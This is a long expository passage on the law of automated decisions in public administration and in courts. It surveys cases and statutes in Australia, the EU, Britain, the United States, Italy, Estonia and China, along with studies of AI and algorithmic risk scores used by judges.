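Software probably can't take an official's place under *Carltona*, although a government lawyer could argue that the minister chose the software, controls it and can answer to Parliament for choosing badly. *Carltona* assumes that somebody has considered the case, and a civil servant can notice that a case is unusual and take it to a superior. Software isn't a delegate in the ordinary sense either, because a delegate takes on duties along with the power, such as giving people a fair hearing, and a program can't owe duties. An official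 may use software as a tool, as long as she reaches the conclusion herself.

Legislatures can allow automated decisions by statute. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. New Zealand's parliament widened the use of automated benefit decisions in May 2026. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, called this "delegating straight-forward decision-making to an automated process" and limited it to decisions that don't require discretion.

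### A letter with no decision behind it

If no statute covers the software, a court may have to decide whether its output counts as a decision, as the Federal Court of Australia had to in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. He asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, meant to collect the tax first and consider the interest later. He typed some details into a template, and the computer produced and sent a letter that he never read. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. The office later waived only a very small part of the interest. If the letter had bound the office,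 Pintarich would have saved about A$318,000.

Two of the three judges ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. They agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured him. But Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

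Justice Kerr, dissenting, compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter and signs it without checking, missing a mistake. Such an official can't later disown the letter by explaining what he had been thinking. Kerr would have asked whether sending the letter was part of the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. He warned that the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

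The computer in this case only filled in a template and didn't assess anything, and the majority accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Their reasoning still causes problems when software does make the assessment. Suppose software refuses a woman's benefit claim and no official looks at it. If that means there was no decision, she may have nothing to appeal against. She could argue that her claim is still waiting for one, but she would go without the money in the meantime. The same reasoning could help someone who receives an automated demand for money, because a debt that depends on an official's decision wouldn't exist without one. Kerr's approach is more predictable for the public, since people can read a letter but can't know what an official was thinking.

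### Australia names a human

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express authority from Parliament before it can make decisions under a statute. The statute must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The law then uses a legal fiction to treat the system's decision as that person's own.

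The nominee is usually a minister or the head of a department, who will never see most of the decisions. They are responsible because of their office, much as ministers are under *Carltona*. Despite the reference to a natural person, the guidance also allows an agency to be the nominee if it is a separate legal entity.

According to OPC, decisions that involve judgement, such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts, raise different issues from decisions based on objective criteria. Senate committees check whether a system would apply fixed criteria where the law requires officials to consider each case on its merits.

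The Australian government has nevertheless moved towards automating judgement. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, proposed to let computers make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the bill's explanatory memorandum defined these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. A statute can therefore declare that a computer has the mental process that was missing in *Pintarich*. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions under the scheme would be harder to review. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to NDIS (2026).

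In July 2026 the government asked its attorney-general to lead work on a general framework for automated decisions, which the Robodebt royal commission had recommended three years earlier. In September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a rival plan, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that her bill would require agencies to disclose their systems, let people override high-risk decisions and offer a fast review.

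### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a benefit would qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office will normally have to rely on legislation, which must at least let people give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

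An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends, or by buying scores from another company and calling them information. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with bought scores in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but called the details a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

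The CJEU (2023) held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, even though it could, and the bank might have that duty but usually wouldn't have the information. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

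The court worded its ruling for credit agencies and contracts, so it doesn't directly cover a benefits office. Its reasoning still applies fairly well, since an office that refuses almost everyone with a high risk score also draws strongly on the score. But SCHUFA decided for itself how to use people's data, whereas a vendor often processes claimants' data on the office's instructions, in which case the GDPR puts the main duties on the office.

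It may also be hard to prove that officials draw strongly on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. Even if officials usually agree with the score, that wouldn't prove they draw strongly on it, so a claimant's lawyer would also need the office's records of how they review cases.

### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

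The CJEU ruled that she had a right to learn which of her data the company had used and how it had arrived at the result, in terms she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. Telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome might be acceptable. A benefits office could write, for example, "You have had four addresses in two years. With two, your score would have been below the limit." The claimant could then correct a wrong address, or argue that moving house has no bearing on entitlement to support.

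The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. Under the ruling, Idaho's claim that its care-budget formula was a trade secret would have had to go through the same process.

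These rights depend on Article 22. If an official really makes the decision, the person affected can still ask for her data, but the right to an explanation may not apply.

### The AI Act's later start

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some decisions that Article 22 leaves out, because its main duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk under the Act. A public body that uses one must follow the maker's instructions, assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand and tell people that it is using the system on them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is short given that the royal commission on Robodebt reported more than seven years after the online scheme began.

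The body must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must let them understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. These rules cover much of what a reviewer needs, but the Act sets no minimum time per case and doesn't expressly protect a reviewer who rejects many recommendations. Lawyers may argue that "support" includes enough time and this protection.

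Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system a right to an explanation. The public body must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an official signs the decision, so it covers many cases that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. EU legislators postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. It is less clear when the right to an explanation starts, because it is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties but depends on their definition of a high-risk system. The Act's bans, including one on social scoring, have applied since February 2025. In social scoring, an organisation rates people's behaviour or character and treats them badly in an unrelated area of life, or out of proportion to what they did.

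### Germany and Italy draw different lines

EU countries decide for themselves which administrative decisions to automate. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities fully automate a decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A computer may calculate a fixed fee, for example, but may not decide whether hardship justifies waiving it.

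A separate German code governs benefits. It permits full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the claimant reports but the automated process would miss. A form that gave claimants no way to report that their employer had recorded the wrong dates would therefore cause a legal problem as well as a practical one.

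Germany's line is clear for a fixed fee but less clear for a risk score. A statute may require claimants to have "sufficient" evidence of their rent, which calls for judgement. A programmer who defines "sufficient" as three bank statements makes that judgement in advance, when writing the code. To decide whether the law left room for judgement, courts would have to look at the statute rather than the code.

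France also restricts the use of learning systems. In 2018 its Constitutional Council ruled that authorities may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. A system that worked like Matthias's lift, which kept changing its behaviour while in use, could not be the sole basis for such a decision.

Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, AI may support administrative work, but a person remains responsible for the procedure and the decision, according to an opinion column in Avanti Online. In guidelines adopted on 9 November 2026, the Agency for Digital Italy asks public bodies to plan their uses of AI, assess the risks, measure the results and organise human oversight.

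A law like this establishes who is responsible, but it can also turn the person who signs into a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for the actions of a system they had little control over. The columnist similarly argues that responsibility becomes a formality if officials routinely accept suggestions they don't understand. As a remedy, whoever prepares a case should know the tool's margin of error, and whoever decides should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its suggestion. Contracts should let public bodies check a system's performance without depending on the seller. Avanti Online adds that only 10 of 36 countries in a 2026 OECD survey reported measuring the effects of AI in government.

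### Britain and the official who signs

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit but has since replaced it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a significant decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". For these decisions, the new Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits. An organisation can use such data in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial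 public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law.

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. When judging it, organisations must consider how far a decision rests on profiling, which includes scoring people, and ministers may make regulations on what counts. The official with 2.4 minutes for each case would be a good test case. The office must provide the four safeguards to claimants only if her involvement isn't meaningful, so it has an incentive to overstate what she does.

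Officials who do make the decision themselves have an older duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to gather the information they need to answer it. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) traces this duty to a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he thought it could not select pupils in time, as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords found that he had not taken reasonable steps to learn whether the council could manage without the teachers.

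Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system as well as the case. For example, an office that refuses benefits based on a model's score might have to know whether anyone had tested the model on similar claims. If a test had shown that 30% of claimants with high scores were entitled to benefits, that figure would be hard to dismiss as unimportant.

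The duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds, because authorities mostly decide for themselves how much to find out. Huq explains that a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. An office that had commissioned one respectable test would probably meet this standard, even if a second test would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether the standard is enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system's reliability becomes more important as officials rely on the system more heavily.

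In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that the police had broken their duty under equality law by never trying to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found that understandable, but held that the police could not pass their duty to the company.

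### Citron on code that makes rules

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law". Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), this means the state must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. For most other decisions, courts apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest against the government's, and consider the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it.

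Automation makes the risk of error easier to measure. In the earlier example, an agency suspended payments to 2,000 people, 600 of whom were entitled to them. A ten-minute check of every file would take one person about 42 working days. If it caught half the errors, it would prevent 300 mistaken suspensions. A judge with these figures would find it hard to accept that the check was too expensive.

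The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the procedural protections in American administrative law don't fit automated government. The law separates general rules from individual cases. Agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and invite comments, while people affected by an individual decision get notice and a hearing. Programmers can change a policy's meaning when they turn it into code, and the changed version then applies to everyone. In effect, unelected programmers have made a new rule without public comment.

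Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. A hearing could help a patient who asked for one, but the system would keep denying Medicaid to the others.

One objection is that officials have always had to interpret policies, and American agencies may issue many manuals and guidelines without inviting comments. Not every line of code needs public consultation. But a caseworker can read a manual and see that it conflicts with the statute, whereas she may be unable to see a rule in the code or depart from it. Citron therefore wanted systems to record the rules applied in each case, agencies to test and publish their code, and hearing officers to explain how far they relied on a computer. She also thought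 agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion.

Her argument needs some adjustment for learned scores, because nobody translates a policy into a model that learns patterns from data. But the public could still usefully comment on the choices people make about a model, such as the cutoff for refusal. The Arkansas ruling against the home-care algorithm, a simpler system, was also based on the lack of public notice.

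### One refusal under three legal systems

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. A vendor's model gives her a score of 82 for the risk that her claim is false, mainly because she has moved four times in two years. Office guidelines recommend refusal above 70. She is entitled to the money, but an official spends two minutes on the file and approves the refusal.

In England, she can ask the department for its reasons, request a reconsideration and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own. She has to prove only that she meets the conditions, not that the model is faulty. She also has the Article 22C safeguards if the official's two minutes don't amount to meaningful involvement. Otherwise, she could ask a court to rule that the department had failed to inquire into the model, but a tribunal appeal would be cheaper and more likely to get her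 the rent.

In an EU country, her lawyer would cite the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the score was the real decision. If the argument succeeded, the office would need legislation authorising that decision and would have to explain how her addresses had affected the result. If it failed, she would depend on national administrative law until the AI Act's right to an explanation clearly applied.

In the United States, the rules of most major benefit programmes would entitle her to notice and a hearing, where she could show that she qualified. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution protects first-time applicants as it protects people who already receive a benefit, though many lower courts have held that it does when the law entitles those applicants to the benefit. If state law required the state to invite comments before adopting a rule, her lawyer might also challenge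 the cutoff of 70 as a rule adopted without them.

| | England | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give reasons | The department | The office, under national law; also under the GDPR if the score counts as the decision | The state agency, in its notice and after a hearing |
| Whom she can sue | The secretary of state; the department for damages if it broke data protection law and harmed her | The office, in national courts; whoever controlled the data for damages under the GDPR | Agency heads, for an order to change the practice; the state for damages only in limited cases |
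| What may stay uncovered | Article 22C safeguards, if the official's involvement was meaningful | An explanation of the score, if the official really decided | Any general right to learn that the agency used a score |

In all three systems, the official who relied on the machine is unlikely to be sued personally. English law treats her decision as the minister's, and American officials are usually immune from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The vendor is also hard to sue, because the claimant has no contract with it and has lost money rather than suffered an injury. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, even if they were not at fault. But it covers harm such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and does not cover the refusal of a benefit.

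A successful appeal also leaves the model and its cutoff in place. The manager can pay this woman and keep refusing other people who have moved four times. The Australian government did much the same with Robodebt, correcting individual cases while it kept the scheme running. To change the cutoff, somebody has to challenge the policy itself, and claimants can do that only if they know the policy exists.

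Many agencies don't disclose that they automate decisions. In October 2025 Australia's information regulator looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to do so. According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four disclosed that they automated decisions. One agency stated that it didn't use AI without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains that, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. A claimant who reads the policy may learn that such a system exists, but not whether it produced the letter she received.

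## May a judge leave a decision to AI?

A claimant who can't get an answer from an agency can go to court, but judges now use AI too. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a 2023 UNESCO survey of people who work in justice systems. Up to 44% had used AI for their work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines on it.

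### What a judge answers for

People usually can't sue judges over their rulings. In 1971 a mother asked an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter. Stump approved it without a hearing and without telling the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth after she married and couldn't conceive. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that she couldn't claim damages from him, because approving the sterilisation was a judicial act.

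Defenders of this immunity usually argue that almost every case has a loser, and that if losers could sue, judges would have a reason to favour whoever seemed likelier to do so. Some countries make exceptions. In Italy, victims of a judge's gross negligence can sue the state, which may then recover part of the money from the judge. Gross negligence includes misrepresenting the facts or the evidence. Il Riformista's *Anche i magistrati scrivono le sentenze con l’IA* argues that it would also include copying a chatbot's fabrication into a judgment.

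Judges are rarely held liable for their mistakes, so their responsibility lies mainly in how they reach and justify a ruling. They must hear both sides and give reasons under their own name. A higher court can reverse them, and misconduct can lead to discipline or removal. Judge Stump heard only the mother, and the girl couldn't appeal an order she didn't know about. Immunity is hard to defend when these safeguards also fail.

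AI could do some of what a judge does. It can take statements, ask questions and respond to every argument, perhaps more patiently than a judge with a full caseload. It can also write reasons, though they may not match how it reached the result, and a higher court can reverse its rulings. But it has no career or reputation to lose, and if it makes a mistake, someone else has to explain why the court relied on it. A person therefore still has to sign the ruling, and the practical question is how much of the work of deciding that person may leave to AI.

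### Summaries and risk scores

The most modest use of AI in court is for research and summary. Italy's highest court of appeal, the Court of Cassation, has tested an agent based on Microsoft's Copilot that reads tax appeals and fills in the form the court uses to sort them. According to Sky TG24's *La Corte di Cassazione utilizza l'AI per smaltire i ricorsi tributari* (2026), the results were good and the court hopes to use AI more widely. Satterthwaite reports that VICTOR, a system at Brazil's Supreme Court, takes seconds to do part of a screening task that takes a person 44 minutes on average.

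Even an AI-written summary can affect the outcome of a case. Palmirani (2026), in *L'IA nella giustizia*, argues that such systems not only give technical support but also change the conditions in which judges decide. If the summary leaves out a taxpayer's second argument and the judge reads nothing else, the judge decides the case without considering that argument.

Risk scores go further because they give the judge information about the defendant. Police in Wisconsin linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score properly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret.

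In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor. The court also required reports containing scores to warn judges that the formula was secret, that nobody had checked it against Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it rated minority offenders as riskier than they were.

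The court still let judges use the score to assess whether someone could live safely under supervision in the community. People who are judged unable to do so usually go to prison, so the permitted use comes close to the forbidden one. It is also hard to test whether a score was "determinative". Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody could check that, perhaps not even the judge. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where the scores are only advisory, and found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Scores can therefore change sentences across a state even if every judge sincerely denies that a score decided any single case.

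### "Perfect": the Palermo judgment

On 17 February 2026 a tax court in Palermo filed judgment 981/2026, which contains a message evidently written by a chatbot. The message is on the third page, between the facts and the reasons, and begins "Perfect" in Italian. In it the chatbot reports having removed duplications, merged repetitive passages and harmonised the logical links, and offers a clean text "ready to be inserted in the judgment". Whoever was preparing the judgment had evidently pasted the message in along with the rest of the text.

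Tp24's *Palermo, il giudice usa l’intelligenza artificiale per la sentenza* (2026) points out that the message is good evidence that someone used AI on the text, but doesn't prove that AI decided the case. The judge may have written the whole judgment and asked only for an edit, though harmonising the logical links in a legal argument can change the argument. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* concludes that nobody reread the text, which is harder to dispute. A judge who misses the word "Perfect" in the middle of a judgment could also miss a change to the reasoning.

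A court in Oristano, in Sardinia, left a chatbot's message in a judgment. The chatbot had offered to write a paragraph of reasons "in the style of a judgment", consistent with the approach the judge wanted to take. The company that had lost the case appealed. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected its challenge, holding that the phrase didn't prove that the judge had left the chatbot to interpret the law, assess the evidence or decide the case, according to L'Unione Sarda's *L’AI indossa la toga* and Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza, Anf*. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego* reports that the company's lawyers have taken the case to the Court of Cassation.

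The wording gives the Cagliari court some support, since it suggests that the judge had already chosen an approach. But the court's test is almost impossible for a losing party to meet, because the best evidence of delegation would be the judge's conversation with the chatbot, which the company doesn't have. An Italian lawyers' association complained of a double standard, because courts have penalised lawyers for citing judgments that AI invented. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody has shown that the Oristano paragraph was wrong. The complaint is fairer about sanctions. Open's *«Ho sistemato la parte finale», la svista del giudice nella sentenza* (2026) reports that Italy's judicial council has apparently set no disciplinary penalty for judges who misuse AI.

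Two American judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, issued orders in 2025 that contained serious errors, including misquoted sources. They withdrew the orders and told a senator who had asked for an explanation that an intern and a law clerk had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Judges have long let clerks write drafts, and the president of the Cagliari Court of Appeal compared AI to a very fast human assistant whose work a judge must check. But unlike AI, a clerk can usually remember why a paragraph says what it does if the judge asks.

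A study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, summarised in Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power*, found that judges in Shenzhen, China, commonly make an initial decision, have a language model write reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. This appears to leave the decision to the judge. La Verità's *Giudice usa l'Intelligenza artificiale, il collega lo grazia* quotes legal commentators who make the same distinction between asking a system to express a conclusion more clearly and asking it who is right.

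Writing the reasons for a decision helps judges test it. Some start with a hunch, find that they can't justify it, and change their minds. American judges say that such a ruling "won't write". A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any result, including a bad one, so a judge who has it write the reasons may never discover that the decision can't be justified. A better practice would be to ask the model for the strongest case against the provisional decision.

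### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019, *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. The story spread widely, and people still cite it. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) called the article misleading and stated that there had been no such project, or even ambition, in the public sector. The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a quick procedure for collecting debts that accounted for about half of all civil cases.

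The *Code of Civil Procedure*, in Riigi Teataja's official English text, sets out the procedure. A creditor files a claim online. The court sends the debtor a proposal to pay, which explains that the court hasn't fully checked the claim. The debtor normally has 15 days to object and doesn't have to give a reason. If the debtor objects, the case goes to ordinary proceedings, unless the creditor has asked to drop it in that event. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce at once. Since 2014 the law has allowed the information system to issue these orders automatically and without a signature, if the system also checks that the legal conditions are met.

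Estonian law lets a machine issue a binding order but not settle a dispute, because an objection takes the case to a judge. Like Robodebt and MiDAS, the procedure treats silence as agreement. It is much safer, though, because an individual debtor must actually receive the papers and can stop the process by objecting, after which the creditor has to prove the debt.

Latvia plans something similar. Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025, *Urgent*) emailed Estonia's justice ministry to ask, on behalf of colleagues at the Latvian ministry, whether Estonia's system had ever produced a wrong order. The colleagues worried about errors in orders that would not be made "by a judge or any other person".

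Estonian officials disagree about whether AI should draft judgments. In June 2026 Kaupo Kruusvee, who chairs the administrative court in Tallinn, said in ERR News' *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims* that AI doesn't draft court decisions "and hopefully never will". But *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Lauri, an adviser in the courts' administration, lists initial drafts of judgments as part of the next step.

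### China's official rule

Il Riformista writes that some Chinese courts have tried platforms on which an algorithm decides minor disputes, officially replacing the judge. Similar reports go back at least to 2019, when journalists visited the internet court in Hangzhou and saw an animated judge on a screen question the parties. Human judges watched and made the main rulings.

In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court told courts that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only for reference or decline to use it, and they remain responsible for their decisions.

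Judges may have less freedom in practice. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The later opinion seems to remove that duty, but a judge whose superiors track rejected recommendations might still find it easier to agree with the system. Official documents contradict the claim that China has authorised machine judges, but they can't show how independently judges decide once the system has recommended an answer.

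### What the rules keep for judges

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132, in force since October 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. It applied to the Palermo judgment. Two weeks after the court filed that judgment, the Consiglio di Presidenza della Giustizia Tributaria, the governing council for Italy's tax judges, adopted its own guidelines, *Delibera n. 275/2026* (2026). The guidelines treat AI as technical support and never as a substitute for the judge.

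The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. It doesn't list purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments. The Act also exempts some systems that only improve work a person has already finished, which might cover an edit like the one in Palermo. The high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it is hard to apply when a judge uses an ordinary chatbot. The Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain human, but the preamble guides interpretation and doesn't itself create duties.

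The Philippine Supreme Court's framework is more practical. According to a column in the Daily Tribune, AI output may never be the "sole, primary or determinative basis" of a ruling, which is stricter than *Loomis*. Judges who use AI must disclose the tool, its purpose and the extent of its use, and declare that they have kept its output. They are personally responsible for the result and can't blame the tool. If Italy had required judges to keep AI output, the Cagliari judges could have compared the chatbot's text with the Oristano judgment.

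In its December 2025 guidelines, UNESCO told judges not to delegate any part of their mandate, according to Rath (2025). The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (CEPEJ, 2025), adopted the same month, require that people always have effective access to a human judge.

| Rule | Legal force | What the judge must keep | What remains uncertain |
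|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding, but most duties start in December 2027 | The final decision, according to the preamble | Whether editing tools and ordinary chatbots count as high-risk |
| Italy's Law 132 | Binding | Law, facts, evidence and ruling | How a losing party can prove delegation |
| Philippine framework | Binding on courts and those who use them | Legal reasoning and conclusions | When output becomes the "primary" basis |
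| UNESCO guidelines | Advisory | The whole judicial mandate | Whether a court would enforce them |
| UN Special Rapporteur | Expert opinion | Every hearing before a tribunal, including small claims | Whether undisputed payment orders need a judge |

Satterthwaite makes the broadest claim, that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires a human judge. The right comes from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which doesn't say whether a tribunal's members must be human. The drafters had no reason to address this in 1966, so the omission supports neither side. Satterthwaite's best argument is about independence. A government or company that designs, trains and updates the system can influence every ruling without contacting a judge. This is a strong objection to a system bought from a vendor, but a weaker one to a system that the judiciary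 controls and outsiders can test.

### The case for a human judge

The first objection is usually that judges must give reasons for their decisions. Francesco Petrelli, who heads Italy's association of criminal lawyers, says in Libero's *Giudice scagionato, "chi gli ha scritto la sentenza"* that a judge must control the criteria for assessing a case, and that opaque algorithms conflict with this duty. UNESCO, as Satterthwaite reports, fears that judges may stop explaining why they reached a result and start explaining why they departed from the machine's. Human judges can also hide their real motives behind well-written reasons, but an appeal court can check those reasons against the evidence, and it could check a machine's reasons the same way. The need for reasons is therefore a stronger argument for careful review than for a ban.

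Mercy is harder to automate. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in *Judge AI* (2025) by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Each judge had decided an invented war crimes appeal, in which the researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court. The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, even when told to act more like a human judge.

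In a later experiment, Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident, a problem that 61 federal judges had faced. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases.

Whether this counts for or against the machine depends on the law. If a rule leaves no choice, a judge who bends it for a likeable defendant treats the next defendant unfairly. But some laws deliberately allow for hardship, and a system that ignored hardship would apply those laws badly. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were often lenient with young offenders whom the tool rated as risky largely because of their age. The tool was probably right that young people reoffend more, but the judges were deciding how much punishment a young person deserves. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments used short written cases, so they provide little evidence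 of how a model would treat a witness who breaks down in court.

The constitutional argument is about who has the authority to judge. Ellex's *Robot judge* describes Estonia's "monopoly of justice", the principle that only judges within the judiciary may administer justice. Under this principle, a judge who quietly lets AI decide is delegating a power she has no authority to delegate, much as the farming committee did in *Allingham*. The principle can't show that a machine judge would be wrong everywhere, because a parliament could amend a constitution.

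Another objection to AI judges is that they lack equal standing with the parties. A human judge lives under the same laws as the parties and could one day be in their position. Being sentenced by something that can't go to prison may seem degrading, even if the sentence is right. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, found that members of the public thought human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave decisions that people could understand. The gap came more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine couldn't understand the parties. Many people's objection may therefore weaken as systems improve, although it is easier to accept an AI judge in a survey than in one's own case.

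### Delay, luck and cost

One argument against insisting on a human judge is that courts today are slow, and a right to a human judge is worth little to people who can't afford to go to court. According to ERR News' *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*, contested civil cases at Estonia's Harju court took 413 days on average. Satterthwaite cites a 2019 survey in which 49% of people had faced a legal problem in the previous two years, and fewer than a third of those had sought advice.

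Courts can also reduce delay without AI. Villu Kõve, the president of Estonia's Supreme Court, learned on a visit to Ireland that a judge there can reportedly handle up to 140 simple cases in a day by talking to the parties in a run-down courtroom. Ireland has one judge for every 28,000 residents, while Estonia has one for every 5,200. In an eight-hour day, 140 cases leave less than three and a half minutes for each, which is not much more than the benefits reviewer had for each of her 200 files. But the Irish judge can ask the parties in person what happened.

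Human judges are also inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues of American asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had an 88% chance of winning asylum before one judge and a 5% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain that gap. Applying one model to everyone could stop the outcome from depending on which judge hears the case.

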